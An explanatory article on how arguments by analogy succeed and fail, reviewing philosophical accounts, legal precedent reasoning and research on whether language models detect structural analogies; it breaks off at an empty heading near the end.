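# Can language models detect flawed arguments by analogy and rebut them fairly?

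## How an argument by analogy works and how it fails

In an argument by analogy, someone concludes that because two things are alike in some ways, what is true of one is also true of the other. Judges reason this way when they apply an old ruling to a new dispute, and voters do when they think about the national budget as they would their own. In *Analogy*, the psychologist Dedre Gentner (2025) defines an analogy as a similarity in which the same system of relations holds among different things, whether or not the things themselves are alike.

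Some arguments by analogy are very good. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann was testing compounds against muscle spasms and noticed that one of them, meperidine, made mice curl their tails into an S, an effect researchers had seen only with morphine. He guessed that meperidine would also relieve pain as morphine does, and it did. Other arguments of the same form are worthless, and philosophers have found it hard to say what makes the difference.

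### The standard form

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), an entry by the philosopher Paul Bartha, gives a form that logic textbooks share, more or less:

1. The source and the target have certain features in common.
2. The source has a further feature, Q.
3. So the target probably has Q as well, or something close to Q.

The source is the familiar case the argument starts from, and the target is the case its conclusion is about. A mapping pairs the objects and relations in the source with those in the target. It can be partial, and in practice people mention only the pairs that matter to them. The economist John Maynard Keynes called the accepted similarities the positive analogy and the accepted differences the negative analogy. The hypothetical analogy is the feature Q that the arguer hopes to carry over to the target.

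Thomas Reid's 1785 argument for life on other planets illustrates the parts of an argument by analogy. The earth is the source, and the target is another planet, such as Mars. Both orbit the sun, turn on an axis and have at least one moon. The earth supports life, so perhaps Mars does too. The philosopher Mary Hesse set out such arguments in a table with one column for each case. Horizontal relations connect similar features across the columns, such as the earth's moon and the moons of Mars. Vertical relations connect features within a column. If having a moon helped make the earth habitable, that would be a vertical relation. Reid offered many horizontal relations but almost no vertical ones.

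The conclusion of an argument by analogy never follows with certainty, even when every premise is true. Sometimes the arguer wants to raise the probability of a claim, and sometimes only to show that it deserves investigation. Reid claimed only that it was "not unreasonable to think" that there was life elsewhere.

### Why counting likenesses is not enough

Grading an analogy by counting likenesses and differences lets through far too many bad inferences. John Stuart Mill held that every resemblance not known to be irrelevant adds something to the probability of the conclusion, and textbooks still advise that more likenesses make an analogy stronger and more differences make it weaker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample from the philosopher Peter Achinstein, which compares the relation "has the same colour as" among swans with the relation "is congruent with" among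 line segments. Both relations are reflexive (each thing bears the relation to itself), symmetric (if a bears it to b, then b bears it to a) and transitive (if a bears it to b and b to c, then a bears it to c). Swans of one colour commonly gather in groups, but the likeness between the two relations does not make it even slightly more likely that congruent line segments do the same.

Counting only the deeper similarities doesn't solve the problem either. Gentner's early theory of analogy gave more weight to matches between systems of connected relations than to isolated matches. This is better than counting surface features, but it can still rank two analogies in the wrong order. For example, microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, so perhaps simple organisms live on Mars. Present-day Mars matches Antarctica better than the Mars of 3.5 billion years ago, which was warmer. But ancient Mars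 was more likely to support life, because the cold that present-day Mars shares with Antarctica works against life.

Both examples lack a connection between the shared features and the inferred one. In *Analogy and Argument*, McKay (1997) disagrees with the textbooks and argues that the strength of the argument depends entirely on whether the shared properties are relevant to the further property. Hesse had already tried to spell this out in 1966 with three requirements for analogies in science. First, the two cases must share observable properties. Second, the relations between properties within the source must be causal, and there must be no compelling reason to deny that causes of the same kind operate in the target. Third, the essential properties and causal relations of the source must not be among the known differences between the two cases. Physicists once modelled heat as a fluid,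 but the analogy became unacceptable under the third requirement when they discovered that heat, unlike a fluid, is not conserved.

Hesse's requirements are broadly right but too strict. Mathematicians argue by analogy, though mathematics involves no causes. In 1749, Benjamin Franklin used twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory to predict that pointed metal rods would attract lightning too. He knew of no causal link between those twelve properties and the thirteenth, attraction to pointed rods. The word "essential" is also a problem, because a difference between two cases can ruin one argument about them and be harmless to another.

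*By Parallel Reasoning* (Bartha, 2009) replaces Hesse's list with two conditions. The first, prior association, requires a clear connection in the source between the shared features and the feature to be inferred. This connection may be a cause, a statistical correlation or a proof. The second, potential for generalisation, requires reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the target, and no critical difference that blocks it. The order matters because one must first state why the source has Q to identify which of its features that explanation uses, and only then check whether the target has them.

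A small piece of geometry shows the method. Of all rectangles with a given perimeter, the square has the largest area. Does the cube, by analogy, have the largest volume of all boxes with a given surface area? One proof about rectangles uses the fact that the geometric mean of positive numbers never exceeds their ordinary average. For sides a and b and perimeter P,

√(ab) ≤ (a + b)/2 = P/4,

so the area ab is at most (P/4)², and it reaches that value only when a = b. The critical feature is the inequality between the two means, and that inequality holds for three numbers as well as for two. Applied to the three face areas ab, bc and ca of a box with surface area A and volume V, it gives

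V^(2/3) = (ab · bc · ca)^(1/3) ≤ (ab + bc + ca)/3 = A/6,

with equality only for the cube. A rectangle and a box differ in any number of ways, but none of the differences touches the step that did the work.

The philosopher John Norton argues that no general formula separates good analogies from bad ones, and that the strength of each depends on particular facts about the cases. Bartha (2020) agrees that no universal schema exists. So anyone who judges an analogy, person or machine, needs to know something about the subject.

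### Questions that test an analogy

The argumentation theorist Douglas Walton took a more practical route. A critical question is a standard question that tests a given type of argument. Calvo Figueras and Agerri (2024), in *Critical Questions Generation*, who had language models write such questions, describe them as tools for exposing an argument's blind spots. Walton (2012), in *Story Similarity in Arguments from Analogy*, lists three for analogies:

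- Do the two cases differ in ways that would undermine the force of the likeness?
- Is the conclusion right in the source case to begin with?
- Is there a third case, also like the source, in which one should draw some other conclusion?

Judith Jarvis Thomson's 1971 argument about abortion, which Walton discusses for another purpose, shows how a critic might use these questions. You wake up to find that music lovers have kidnapped you and connected your kidneys to an unconscious violinist, who will die unless you stay connected for nine months. Most people think you may disconnect yourself. Thomson inferred that a woman may end a pregnancy even if the fetus has a right to life. A critic using the first question could object that the kidnapped person did nothing to bring the situation about, so the analogy applies only to pregnancies that result from rape. A critic using the second could deny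 that you may disconnect the violinist. A critic using the third could offer a counter-analogy in which a ship's captain discovers a stowaway in mid-ocean. The captain never agreed to carry the stowaway but still may not throw them overboard.

A critic can use these questions to decide where to look, but they don't settle which similarities and differences matter. Macagno, Walton and Tindale make the same point in *Analogical Arguments* about a slightly different list of four questions. To settle what matters, the critic has to go back to why the conclusion holds in the source case.

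### Predictions and demands for consistency

*Analogies and Missing Premises* (Govier, 1989) distinguishes two kinds of analogy. An inductive analogy starts from a real case and predicts a fact about another. Campaigners argue inductively when they say that citizens can abolish war because citizens abolished slavery. Their argument depends on whether citizens' campaigns really ended slavery and whether the institutions that sustain war would resist reform in the same way. An a priori analogy may start from an invented case, such as Thomson's violinist, and pointing out that the case is invented does not weaken the argument. Its conclusion is a decision about how to treat or describe the target, and it relies on the principle that one should treat relevantly similar cases alike.

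One of Govier's examples is a reader's 1989 letter to *Time* about Frank Lorenzo, the chairman of Eastern Airlines, who had sought protection from the airline's creditors. The letter compared him to a young man who kills his parents and then begs the court for mercy because he is an orphan. No discovery about real orphans could weaken this argument, but it could be weakened by a reason for treating the airline differently, for instance that bankruptcy protection also serves employees and passengers who had no part in the airline's decline.

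Courts use many analogies of this second kind. In 1932 the House of Lords held a manufacturer liable to a customer who fell ill after drinking ginger beer from a bottle with a dead snail in it, because harm was foreseeable if the manufacturer didn't take reasonable care and the customer had no chance to examine the contents. A later court extended the principle to an engineering firm whose careless repair made a lift collapse. But the principle did not cover a workman injured by a defective crane, because he had been able to inspect the crane and knew of the defects. A crane is as similar to a ginger-beer bottle as a lift is, but the workman's chance to inspect it was the relevant difference because the original ruling relied partly on the customer having no such chance.

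The two kinds mix in practice. Guarini, in a commentary on Govier's work, points out that some of the a priori examples have a strong empirical component. The letter about Lorenzo depends on the factual claim that the chairman had stripped the airline of its best assets.

Govier also warns against criticising such arguments by refuting a general premise that the critic has supplied. For example, one can turn the letter into a deduction by adding the premise "nobody who creates their own bad situation deserves mercy in it", then refute that premise with a counterexample. But the writer never stated the premise and may have relied on something narrower. Govier grants that if an analogy is right, some general claim must be true. Often, though, nobody can say exactly which one, and refuting the wrong one does not refute the analogy. Govier therefore advises that it is usually better to compare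 the two cases directly and show where they differ. This advice is sound even if these analogies are deductions, as other philosophers hold.

### Four ways to fail

An argument by analogy can fail through an irrelevant likeness, where the shared features are real but have no bearing on the inferred one, as with the swans and the line segments. It can also fail through a relevant difference, where the source and target differ in a way that weakens the reason for carrying the conclusion across, as with the workman's chance to inspect the crane. Any two cases differ somewhere, so merely listing differences is not an objection to the argument.

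An argument by analogy can also fail because its claim about the source is false. If slavery had collapsed for purely economic reasons, its end would be little evidence of what campaigners can do against war, however alike the two institutions were. The conclusion may also be stronger than the likeness supports. Reid's list of resemblances might justify pointing a telescope at Mars, but it could never justify announcing that Mars has inhabitants.

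From here on, "false analogy" means an argument by analogy that fails because the similarity does not support the conclusion or because a relevant difference defeats it. A false claim about the source is, strictly speaking, a different fault, an untrue premise, and a critic can expose it without examining the comparison.

### The household and the state

An argument from public life puts all of this to use. A household that overspends every year goes bankrupt; a state is like a household; so a state that runs a deficit every year goes bankrupt. According to Barnes and Hicks (2022), in *Are Policy Analogies Persuasive?*, a prominent explanation for the public's acceptance of austerity is that voters understand government deficits through this comparison. The argument is a prediction, so it belongs to Govier's inductive kind. Its mapping looks like this:

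| Household (source) | State (target) |
|---|---|
| Wages and other income | Tax revenue |
| Spending above income | Budget deficit |
| Loans from a bank | Bonds sold to investors |
| Interest on the loans | Interest on the bonds |
| The bank refuses further credit | Investors refuse to buy new bonds |
| Bankruptcy | Default |

The pairs are sensible and connected. In the household, overspending adds to debt, interest takes a growing share of income, the bank eventually stops lending, and the household cannot pay. The argument therefore has a prior association in Bartha's sense, and the association is causal. This chain depends on three features of a household. It has a limited working life, and its lenders want their money back before the income stops. It cannot raise its income by decree, and it cannot create the money it owes. The Levy Economics Institute (2024) lists the same three points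 as differences between households and most governments: lifespan, the power to tax and the power to issue currency.

Lifespan matters more than it may seem. The St. Louis Fed's *Making Sense of the National Debt* (2019) explains that people try to clear their debts before they retire or die, whereas governments expect to go on indefinitely and can borrow again to repay old loans. The United States had run a deficit in 76 of the previous 90 years. Some arithmetic shows how this can continue. Suppose that a state's deficit, interest included, is a fixed share f of national income every year, and that national income grows at a rate g. If d is the ratio of debt to income, then each year

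d(this year) = d(last year)/(1 + g) + f,

and the ratio settles at f(1 + g)/g. With a deficit of 3 per cent and growth of 5 per cent it settles at 63 per cent. The debt itself grows for ever, and its weight relative to income does not. A household could do the same if its income grew for ever and its members never retired.

The power to tax lets a state raise its income by law, though only up to what the economy can bear. The third difference, currency, is the most contested. The Levy Economics Institute concludes that the US government, as sole issuer of the dollar, can always service its debt and that perpetual deficits are therefore sustainable. But in a March 2019 poll cited by the St. Louis Fed, 88 per cent of the economists surveyed rejected the idea that countries borrowing in their own currency need not worry about deficits. A state that prints money to pay its creditors may avoid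 default but cause hyperinflation, as Germany did in 1921–23 and Zimbabwe in 2007–09.

Because of these three differences, it does not follow that yearly deficits lead to bankruptcy, but part of the comparison holds. States pay interest on their debt, as households do. US interest payments came to $523 billion in the 2018 fiscal year, which the government could have spent on something else. A debt that keeps growing faster than income may become unsustainable for either borrower. And when a state borrows in a foreign currency, the difference in currency disappears, because the state cannot create that currency any more than a household can. The Bank of Canada (2025) counts 11 states in default on foreign-currency bonds in 2024, among them Venezuela, Lebanon and Sri Lanka, and only two in default on debt in their own currency. No advanced economy was in default. These counts do not isolate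 the effect of currency, since states with weak finances often have to borrow in a foreign one. But the opposite claim, that a state with its own currency cannot default, is false, because Ethiopia had defaulted on $5.3 billion of local-currency debt.

A language model is a computer program that learns from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which lets it answer questions about an argument or write a reply to one. A model can detect the flaw in the household argument just by giving the correct verdict, but a fair rebuttal has to state the argument as its supporters mean it, name the differences that defeat it and concede the parts that still hold. Success at one task therefore doesn't prove success at the other.

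## Whether models see structure beneath surface likeness

To judge the household argument, one must first identify the things it pairs. It pairs wages with tax revenue, although a pay slip looks nothing like a tax code. According to Gentner's structure-mapping theory (1983), people find such pairs by lining up the relations in the two cases. *StoryAnalogy* (2023), a collection of paired stories for testing language models, illustrates this with the hydrogen atom and the solar system. The two differ enormously in size, but their objects move relative to one another in a similar way.

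Higher-order relations, which are relations between relations, matter most in the theory, chiefly the relation of one event causing another. Gentner and two colleagues wrote 18 story problems in 1993 to test whether people notice them. *Modeling Understanding of Story-Based Analogies Using Large Language Models* (Inani, Kabra and colleagues, 2025) reprints one. A teacher wants a raise, the principal raises only his own salary, and she burns his office in revenge. The reader then compares two stories about a sailor named McGhee. In one, the captain announces a holiday for himself but keeps the crew on board, so McGhee blows up the captain's cabin. In the other, McGhee attacks the cabin out of impatience, and afterwards the captain goes on holiday while the crew stays to make repairs. Both stories have the same people and nearly the same events, but only the first is about revenge. Psychologists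 call the second a "false analogy", although it doesn't make an argument.

A near analogy shares wording and subject with its source as well as relations, while a far analogy, such as the teacher and the sailor, shares only the relations. A model that tracks surface likeness would do well on near analogies, but it would also accept bad comparisons because the subjects match and miss good ones from distant subjects. In the negligence cases, such a model would group the crane with the lift but might not connect either with a bottle of ginger beer.

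### GPT-3 against the students

The dispute over whether language models can recognize structure beneath surface likeness began in December 2022. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022) gave the same problems to students at the University of California, Los Angeles, and to OpenAI's GPT-3 (text-davinci-003), which had not been trained on the tasks.

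One task used letter strings. If a b c d becomes a b c e, what does i j k l become? Most people answer i j k m. Harder versions double the letters, reverse their order or insert distractors. GPT-3 scored above the average of 57 students on this task, and above the average of 40 students on "digit matrices", three-by-three grids of digits with the last cell missing. The researchers invented the digit matrices for the study, so the matrices could not have been in GPT-3's training text. De Varda, Saponaro and Marelli (2025) replicated the study under the same title, *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, and confirmed the effects on the matrices with another model, Mixtral-8x7B.

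The students did clearly better than GPT-3 on Gentner's stories. Fifteen of the 54 students chose the right story every time, while GPT-3's choices on far analogies did not differ significantly from guessing. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3 in a first trial, and Webb and colleagues expected larger models to become more sensitive to causal relations. They concluded that GPT-3 had acquired a very general ability to find and extend relational patterns.

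### Scrambled alphabets

The first objection was that the ordinary alphabet is everywhere in a model's training text. A model might complete a b c d from familiarity and have no grasp of "next letter" as a relation. Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, argued that the comparison with students was unsuitable for measuring general reasoning, and they tested GPT-3 with a scrambled alphabet. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in the preprint of *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, work through an item that uses this alphabet. Two stretches of it are enough to solve the item:

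… k w b f z t … and, further on, … q a h v g m …

If q a h v becomes q a h m, what does k w b f become? Only the last letter changes, from v to m. In the scrambled order, m comes two places after v, with g between them. Two places after f, with z between them, is t, so the answer is k w b t. Someone who used the ordinary alphabet would write k w b h, and someone who just replaced the last letter with m would write k w b m.

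Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested the objection systematically. They reordered 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet, or replaced the letters with other symbols, and gave the resulting problems to about 260 people and three GPT models. On the simplest problems, where source and target differ only in their letters, people averaged 75 per cent across all the alphabets, GPT-3 49 per cent and GPT-4 45 per cent. People did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models' scores fell as the alphabet became less familiar. On the hardest problems, people and models both did badly, and this contrast disappeared.

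Lewis and Mitchell also moved the empty cell of a digit matrix away from the bottom right corner, and GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81 to 48 per cent. People scored 72 per cent on the original grids and 77 per cent on the altered ones. On the 18 far-analogy stories, GPT-4 chose correctly every time when the right story came first but only 13 times when it came second. People scored 78 per cent in either order.

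Lewis and Mitchell also noticed that the right story often followed the source sentence by sentence, so a reader could find it without thinking about causes. They rewrote the right stories to remove this help. GPT-4's score fell from 86 to 72 per cent, and people's fell from 78 to 70. With only 18 stories, the difference between the two drops may be due to chance, but the drop in people's scores suggests that the original stories had helped them too.

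### Was counting the obstacle?

Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled alphabets tested counting as well as analogy. They argued that a model must work out each letter's position in an unfamiliar list to solve such a problem, and that language models of the time counted badly. GPT-4 could give the distance between two letters of the scrambled alphabet in only 11 per cent of cases.

The published version of the reply, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025), reports a direct test. GPT-4 alone solved 21.7 per cent of the scrambled problems. A version that could write and run computer code performed about as well as people, without being told to use code or that positions mattered. When the researchers told this version not to run code, it solved only 22.5 per cent. This control is the strongest part of their case because it links the improvement to running code. Telling GPT-4 to reason step by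 step also helped, but not enough to match people. The preprint adds a check against memorisation, in which the version with code did almost as well on a second, newly made alphabet as on the first.

Lewis and Mitchell were not persuaded, replying that these problems only require knowing what "next" means in the alphabet at hand, not that b is the sixth letter. GPT-4 met that requirement. It was always right when asked for the letter after a given one, even when the alphabet was reordered. Code also helped less with sorting a string or repairing a wrong letter, where numbering the letters is less useful. Webb and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection, arguing that when people reason by analogy, they turn an unfamiliar problem into a familiar one.

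The control shows that GPT-4 could find many of the relations once a tool handled the positions, which is evidence against the claim that it merely recited its training text. But trouble counting in a scrambled alphabet cannot explain why GPT-4 failed when the empty cell moved, since it could say where the cell was in nine cases out of nine. It also cannot explain why the order of two stories changed the answer.

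### What the models of 2026 do

The letter-string gap has since closed for the strongest models. *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* (Long, Xu and Parhi, 2026) tested five models on 1,200 of the scrambled problems each. Half the problems use neighbouring letters and half use steps of two, as in the worked item.

| Solver | Neighbouring letters | Steps of two |
|---|---|---|
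| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |
| People, in the earlier study by Webb and colleagues | – | 51.5% |

Four of the five models beat the human score on steps of two. Long and colleagues describe no code tool, only a setting for how much GPT-5.4 reasons before it answers, so step-by-step reasoning now seems to be enough for problems that GPT-4 needed code to solve. The weaker models have uneven skills. On steps of two, Qwen3.8-27B repaired a sequence with one wrong letter in 3 per cent of cases, and even Kimi-K3 did so in only 48 per cent.

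All the problems use the same scrambled alphabet and have been public since 2023, so some models may have trained on them. GPT-5.4 scored 89 per cent on neighbouring letters at low reasoning effort and 99 per cent at high effort, which looks more like working the answers out than recalling them. Testing the models on a new alphabet would settle this. Long and colleagues did not move empty cells or reorder stories, so their results don't show whether those weaknesses remain.

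### Stories with the same moral

Stories are closer to real arguments than letters are, and older models did worse on them. Inani and colleagues ran Gentner's 18 story problems a hundred times each on models from 2024, listing the right answer first in half the runs. GPT-4o scored 82 per cent, while Llama-3.1-70B and people both scored 85 per cent. When the models first wrote themselves hints about the stories, GPT-4o scored 89 per cent and Llama-3.1-70B scored 92 per cent.

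Although this looks like human-level performance, a high score on these stories is weak evidence that a model has understood who took revenge for what. In the same study, the researchers used BERT, a much older language model, to turn each story into a list of numbers, and picked whichever option had numbers closer to the source's. This method was right on 78 per cent of the problems without comparing causes. The larger models also had difficulty with different problems than people did.

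Newer collections are designed to separate surface from structure. ARN (Analogical Reasoning over Narratives) consists of short stories that crowdworkers wrote to illustrate proverbs, and two stories count as analogous if they illustrate the same proverb. The hardest problems require choosing a far analogy, which has the same message but a different subject, over a near disanalogy, which has a similar subject but a different message. *Enhancing Structural Mapping with LLM-derived Abstractions for Analogical Reasoning in Narratives* (Khojasteh, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an overworked man keeps working hard and gets a raise. The right match is a story about a couple who reach their second anniversary after a series of hardships, and the wrong one ends in a rejection.

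According to Khojasteh and colleagues, language models in tests of this kind from 2023 and 2024 matched people on near analogies but often scored below random guessing on far ones. To score below chance, a model has to favor the wrong story, as it would if it followed surface likeness. Longer stories add to the difficulty. Larger models did better on AnaloBench, another collection of stories, but *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) notes that their advantage shrank as the stories grew longer.

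One remedy is to make the mapping a separate step. Khojasteh and colleagues had language models break each story into events and give each event a more general label. For example, "Johnny had too many projects" was labelled a struggle, and a raise was labelled a gain. A conventional program then paired the labelled events of the two stories and scored the match. The labels consistently improved the results, and the models and program together did as well as language models answering alone, or better. It remained difficult to choose labels at the right level of generality and to handle causes that a story leaves unstated.

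### What a model represents and what it answers

A model may answer wrongly because it didn't represent the structure or because it represented the structure but didn't use it, and the answer alone doesn't show which. Researchers try to tell these cases apart with a probe, a small classifier that they train on the numbers a model computes as it processes text. If the probe can sort real analogies from lookalikes, those numbers encode the difference in some form.

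Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious Case of Analogies*, trained probes on *StoryAnalogy* problems, each with a source story, an analogous story and a story that shared nouns with the source. In the middle layers of Qwen2.5-14B, a fairly small open model, the probes distinguished the last two with 83 per cent accuracy. The researchers also measured how closely the model's internal representations of the words in one story could be paired with those in another. The source paired better with the analogous story when the model answered correctly, and mostly paired better with the story that shared its nouns when the model answered wrongly.

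The same study found a second kind of failure in word analogies such as "*Persuasion* is to Jane Austen as *1984* is to". Replacing the first pair with one that had worked elsewhere corrected up to 38 per cent of the errors. In up to 38 per cent of the remaining cases, copying the model's internal state at the second term (Jane Austen) onto the linking word "as" produced the right answer. In those cases the model had represented the relation but failed to apply it to the new case. People mostly struggle to find the relation, then apply it easily.

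*When Models Know More Than They Say* (McGovern, Craig and colleagues, April 2026) compared probes with prompted answers on parallel narratives and parallel rhetoric. The narratives were 872 stories from ARN. The rhetoric came from 80 Latin sermons by Augustine, in which an expert had marked phrases built on the same pattern, such as "health might be wounded" and "life might die". In both tasks, the model or probe ranked candidates by how well they paralleled a given passage. The scores below are mean average precision, which reaches 1 when every true parallel ranks above every false one.

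| Method | Narratives | Rhetoric |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (1 billion parameters), probe | 0.35 | 0.93 |
| The same model, prompted | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3 (8 billion parameters), prompted | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| GPT-5.2, prompted | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, prompted | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Distance between passages alone | – | 0.98 |

McGovern and colleagues read the rhetoric column as evidence that small models contain knowledge that prompting does not bring out. The last row weakens that reading, because a method that used only the distance between two passages beat every probe of the model's representations. Parallel phrases in a sermon usually stand close together, so the probe may have picked up position in the text along with rhetoric. The prompted models received the candidates in random order, which removed much of that cue, so the difference between 0.93 and 0.18 is not a clean measure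 of hidden knowledge.

The narrative column is more relevant to arguments. The probe did no better there than prompting the Llama models, so there is no sign that they understand more than their answers show. When prompted, they ranked a true parallel above a false one at about the rate expected by chance. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 89 per cent of pairs. The candidates included near disanalogies as well as far analogies, so a model relying on surface likeness alone would not have scored that high. This is the best evidence here that recent models see structure across subjects. But the score pools near and far analogies, so a model could reach it while still getting many of the hardest comparisons wrong.

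### When every answer is plausible

Large models now solve ordinary word analogies well. In *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy* (2026), raters scored word-analogy completions written by people and by six models. Of 1,869 completions that only models had produced, 217 scored higher than the best human answer to the same problem. But most such tests have one defensible answer. In real disputes, several comparisons often fit to some degree, and people have to judge which fits best and in what respect.

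Das and Balke (2025), in *From Prototypical to Relational*, built 1,210 multiple-choice problems of that kind. Washington is to the United States as which of these: Seoul to South Korea, Moroni to Comoros, Kingstown to Saint Vincent, or Ottawa to Canada? All four cities are capitals, so the researchers made three answer keys. One rewards the most typical example, and here it gives Ottawa. Another compares the sentences in which Wikipedia mentions each pair. The third rewards shared relations and gives Seoul. For this key, GPT-4.1 listed the relations within each pair and ranked them by importance. If s(r) is the importance of relation r to a pair, the match between pairs a and b is

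match(a, b) = Σ s_a(r) · s_b(r),

where the sum runs over the relations that both pairs have.

GPT-4.1 chose Ottawa, and both models favoured the typicality key over the relational key across the full set of problems. Without special instructions, GPT-4.1 agreed with the typicality key on 42 per cent of problems and the relational key on 30 per cent, while GPT-4o-mini agreed with them on 53 and 24 per cent. Guessing would give 25 per cent. This result proves little on its own, since nobody had told the models which key to use and Ottawa is a reasonable answer. A second condition provides stronger evidence. The prompt listed the relations of the first pair and told the model to compare and score the overlap, but GPT-4.1's agreement with the relational key rose only to 31 per cent.

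Das and Balke conclude that the models rely on typicality and association instead of relations. The relational key is too unreliable to fully support that conclusion. Its rankings come from a language model, and the researchers checked them against human experts on only 12 pairs. Every importance score is positive, so each additional shared relation raises the total, and pairs with many recorded relations have an advantage whether or not they are better analogies. The models tested also date from 2025 or earlier. Still, the result shows that a model can do well on analogy tests with one right answer and yet choose by fame or familiarity when several answers fit.

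### Matching an analogy and judging an argument

None of these tests requires a model to decide whether a likeness supports a conclusion. In the letter-string tests, an answer counts as correct because most people agree on the rule. In the story tests, the model picks the closer option and never has to reject a close match as irrelevant.

A model can correctly match the parts of two situations and still draw the wrong conclusion from them. In an early experiment, Webb and colleagues gave GPT-3 a puzzle from a study in which children had to move gumballs to a bowl out of reach, using objects such as a cardboard tube and a walking cane. They first gave it a story about a genie who moves jewels between two bottles. When asked to compare the story with the puzzle, GPT-3 named all the main correspondences, but its proposed solutions made no mechanical sense because it lacked enough knowledge of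 how the objects would behave. GPT-3 is long out of date, but a newer model could fill in every row of the table that pairs the household with the state and still wrongly predict that yearly deficits end in bankruptcy. The closest match also does not always make the best argument, as the comparison of Mars with Antarctica showed.

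## Finding the difference that breaks an analogy

To reject a comparison, a critic has to find a difference between the source and the target and show that it matters. Lawyers do this with precedents, the earlier decisions that courts in common-law countries such as England and the United States normally have to follow when the facts are similar. A lawyer with a favourable precedent argues by analogy that the client is in the same position as the claimant who won, and so should win too. The precedent is the source and the current case is the target. The opposing lawyer tries to distinguish the precedent, which means showing that the two cases differ in a way that justifies a different result. The court in the crane case distinguished the ginger-beer ruling in this way.

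A precedent binds later courts only through the reasoning its result depended on (the *ratio decidendi*), not through remarks made in passing (the *obiter dicta*). A difference between two cases that affects only a passing remark therefore doesn't stop the precedent from applying. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (Linna and Linna, 2025) lists telling binding reasoning from passing remarks among the hard problems for AI in judicial decisions.

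### Three steps and 26 factors

Researchers have been turning this practice into exact rules for more than thirty years, mostly using American trade-secret law. In these disputes the plaintiff, usually a company, accuses the defendant, often a former employee or a competitor, of misusing confidential information. *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (2021) describes how an early program called HYPO argued such disputes in three steps. One side cites the precedent that best fits the current case. The other side distinguishes it or cites a counterexample that fits at least as well. The first side then distinguishes the counterexample, or downplays the difference by pointing to another fact that makes up for it.

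A later system, CATO, describes each case as a set of factors, each a typical pattern of facts that favours one side. Zhang and Ashley (2026) explain in *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* that legal experts derived CATO's 26 factors from accounts of real cases. Thirteen favour the plaintiff, such as "the defendant signed a nondisclosure agreement", and thirteen favour the defendant, such as "the plaintiff disclosed the information in a public forum".

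CATO also arranges the factors in a hierarchy. Each factor is evidence about a broader concern, such as whether the plaintiff tried to keep the information secret. These concerns bear on the issues a court must decide, such as whether the information was a trade secret. In this hierarchy, one fact can make up for another only if both bear on the same concern or issue.

### When a difference counts

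Zhang, Gray and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*, turned CATO's approach into rules that a program can apply. Let F₁ be the set of factors in the current case, F₂ the set in the precedent, and o₂ the side that won the precedent. A factor f favours the side s(f). It is a distinction if either of these holds:

- f is in F₂ but not in F₁, and s(f) = o₂. The earlier winner had an advantage that is missing now.
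- f is in F₁ but not in F₂, and s(f) ≠ o₂. The side that lost before has an advantage now that it lacked then.

Many distinctions are harmless, and the hierarchy separates these from the rest. Each link in the hierarchy is strong or weak, and a path from a factor up to a concern is strong only if all its links are strong. A weak path is blocked when the same case contains a factor for the other side with a strong path to the same concern. A factor gives effective support to a concern if its path is strong, or weak but unblocked.

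A distinction is a factor that one case has and the other lacks. A lawyer can emphasise it if it gives effective support to one side on some issue or concern, and the other case has no effective support for that side on the same issue or concern. The opponent can downplay it if a different factor gives the other case that support. A significant distinction, which is a precise version of a relevant difference, is one that a lawyer can emphasise and the opponent cannot downplay.

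On any single concern, a distinction can be emphasised or downplayed, but not both, because the other case either has a substitute or doesn't. But a factor may support several concerns and issues, so a lawyer may emphasise the distinction on one while the opponent downplays it on another. Under these rules, a substitute on any of them makes the distinction insignificant, so anyone applying the rules has to check them all.

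### One dispute from start to finish

In an example from Zhang and colleagues, Company A sues a former employee for stealing trade secrets. The employee knew that the information was confidential, but Company A had no security measures and had signed away confidentiality. The employee's lawyer argues that Company A should lose because Company B, which also had no security measures, lost an earlier case against a former employee.

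| Factor | Favours | Company A | Company B | Distinction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No security measures | Employee | Yes | Yes | No |
| Waiver of confidentiality | Employee | Yes | No | No |
| Employee knew the information was confidential | Company | Yes | No | Yes |

Both cases lack security measures, so that fact cannot distinguish them. The waiver is a difference, but it strengthens the employee's argument, because it favours the employee and an employee won the precedent without one. A critic who listed every difference would include the waiver and damage Company A's case.

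The employee's knowledge favours the company. In the hierarchy, it supports the concern that the defendant had notice of confidentiality, which in turn supports the company on the issue of whether the two parties had a confidential relationship. Company B had no factor in its favour on either point, so Company A's lawyer can emphasise the difference. To downplay it, the employee's lawyer would need to show that Company B had other evidence of a confidential relationship and still lost. If B's employee had signed a nondisclosure agreement, for example, the lawyer could reply that B had also shown a confidential relationship and lost anyway. But the only factor in B's case favours the employee, so the distinction is significant and the analogy with Company B fails.

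Company A may still lose. It had no security measures and waived confidentiality, and a court could hold that these facts outweigh what the employee knew. The distinction removes one argument for the employee without proving the company's claim. *Using Argumentation Schemes to Model Legal Reasoning (2022)* describes how judges weigh the factors for each side on each issue, following precedent about which set is stronger. In a 1979 Delaware case, for example, the plaintiff had disclosed its information during negotiations but the defendant knew it was confidential, and the decision supports finding a confidential relationship on such facts. Where no precedent settles the balance, judges have to choose, and no hierarchy drawn up in advance can make that choice for them. According to Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, they turn to considerations such as justice, policy and principle.

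### How the models of 2025 did

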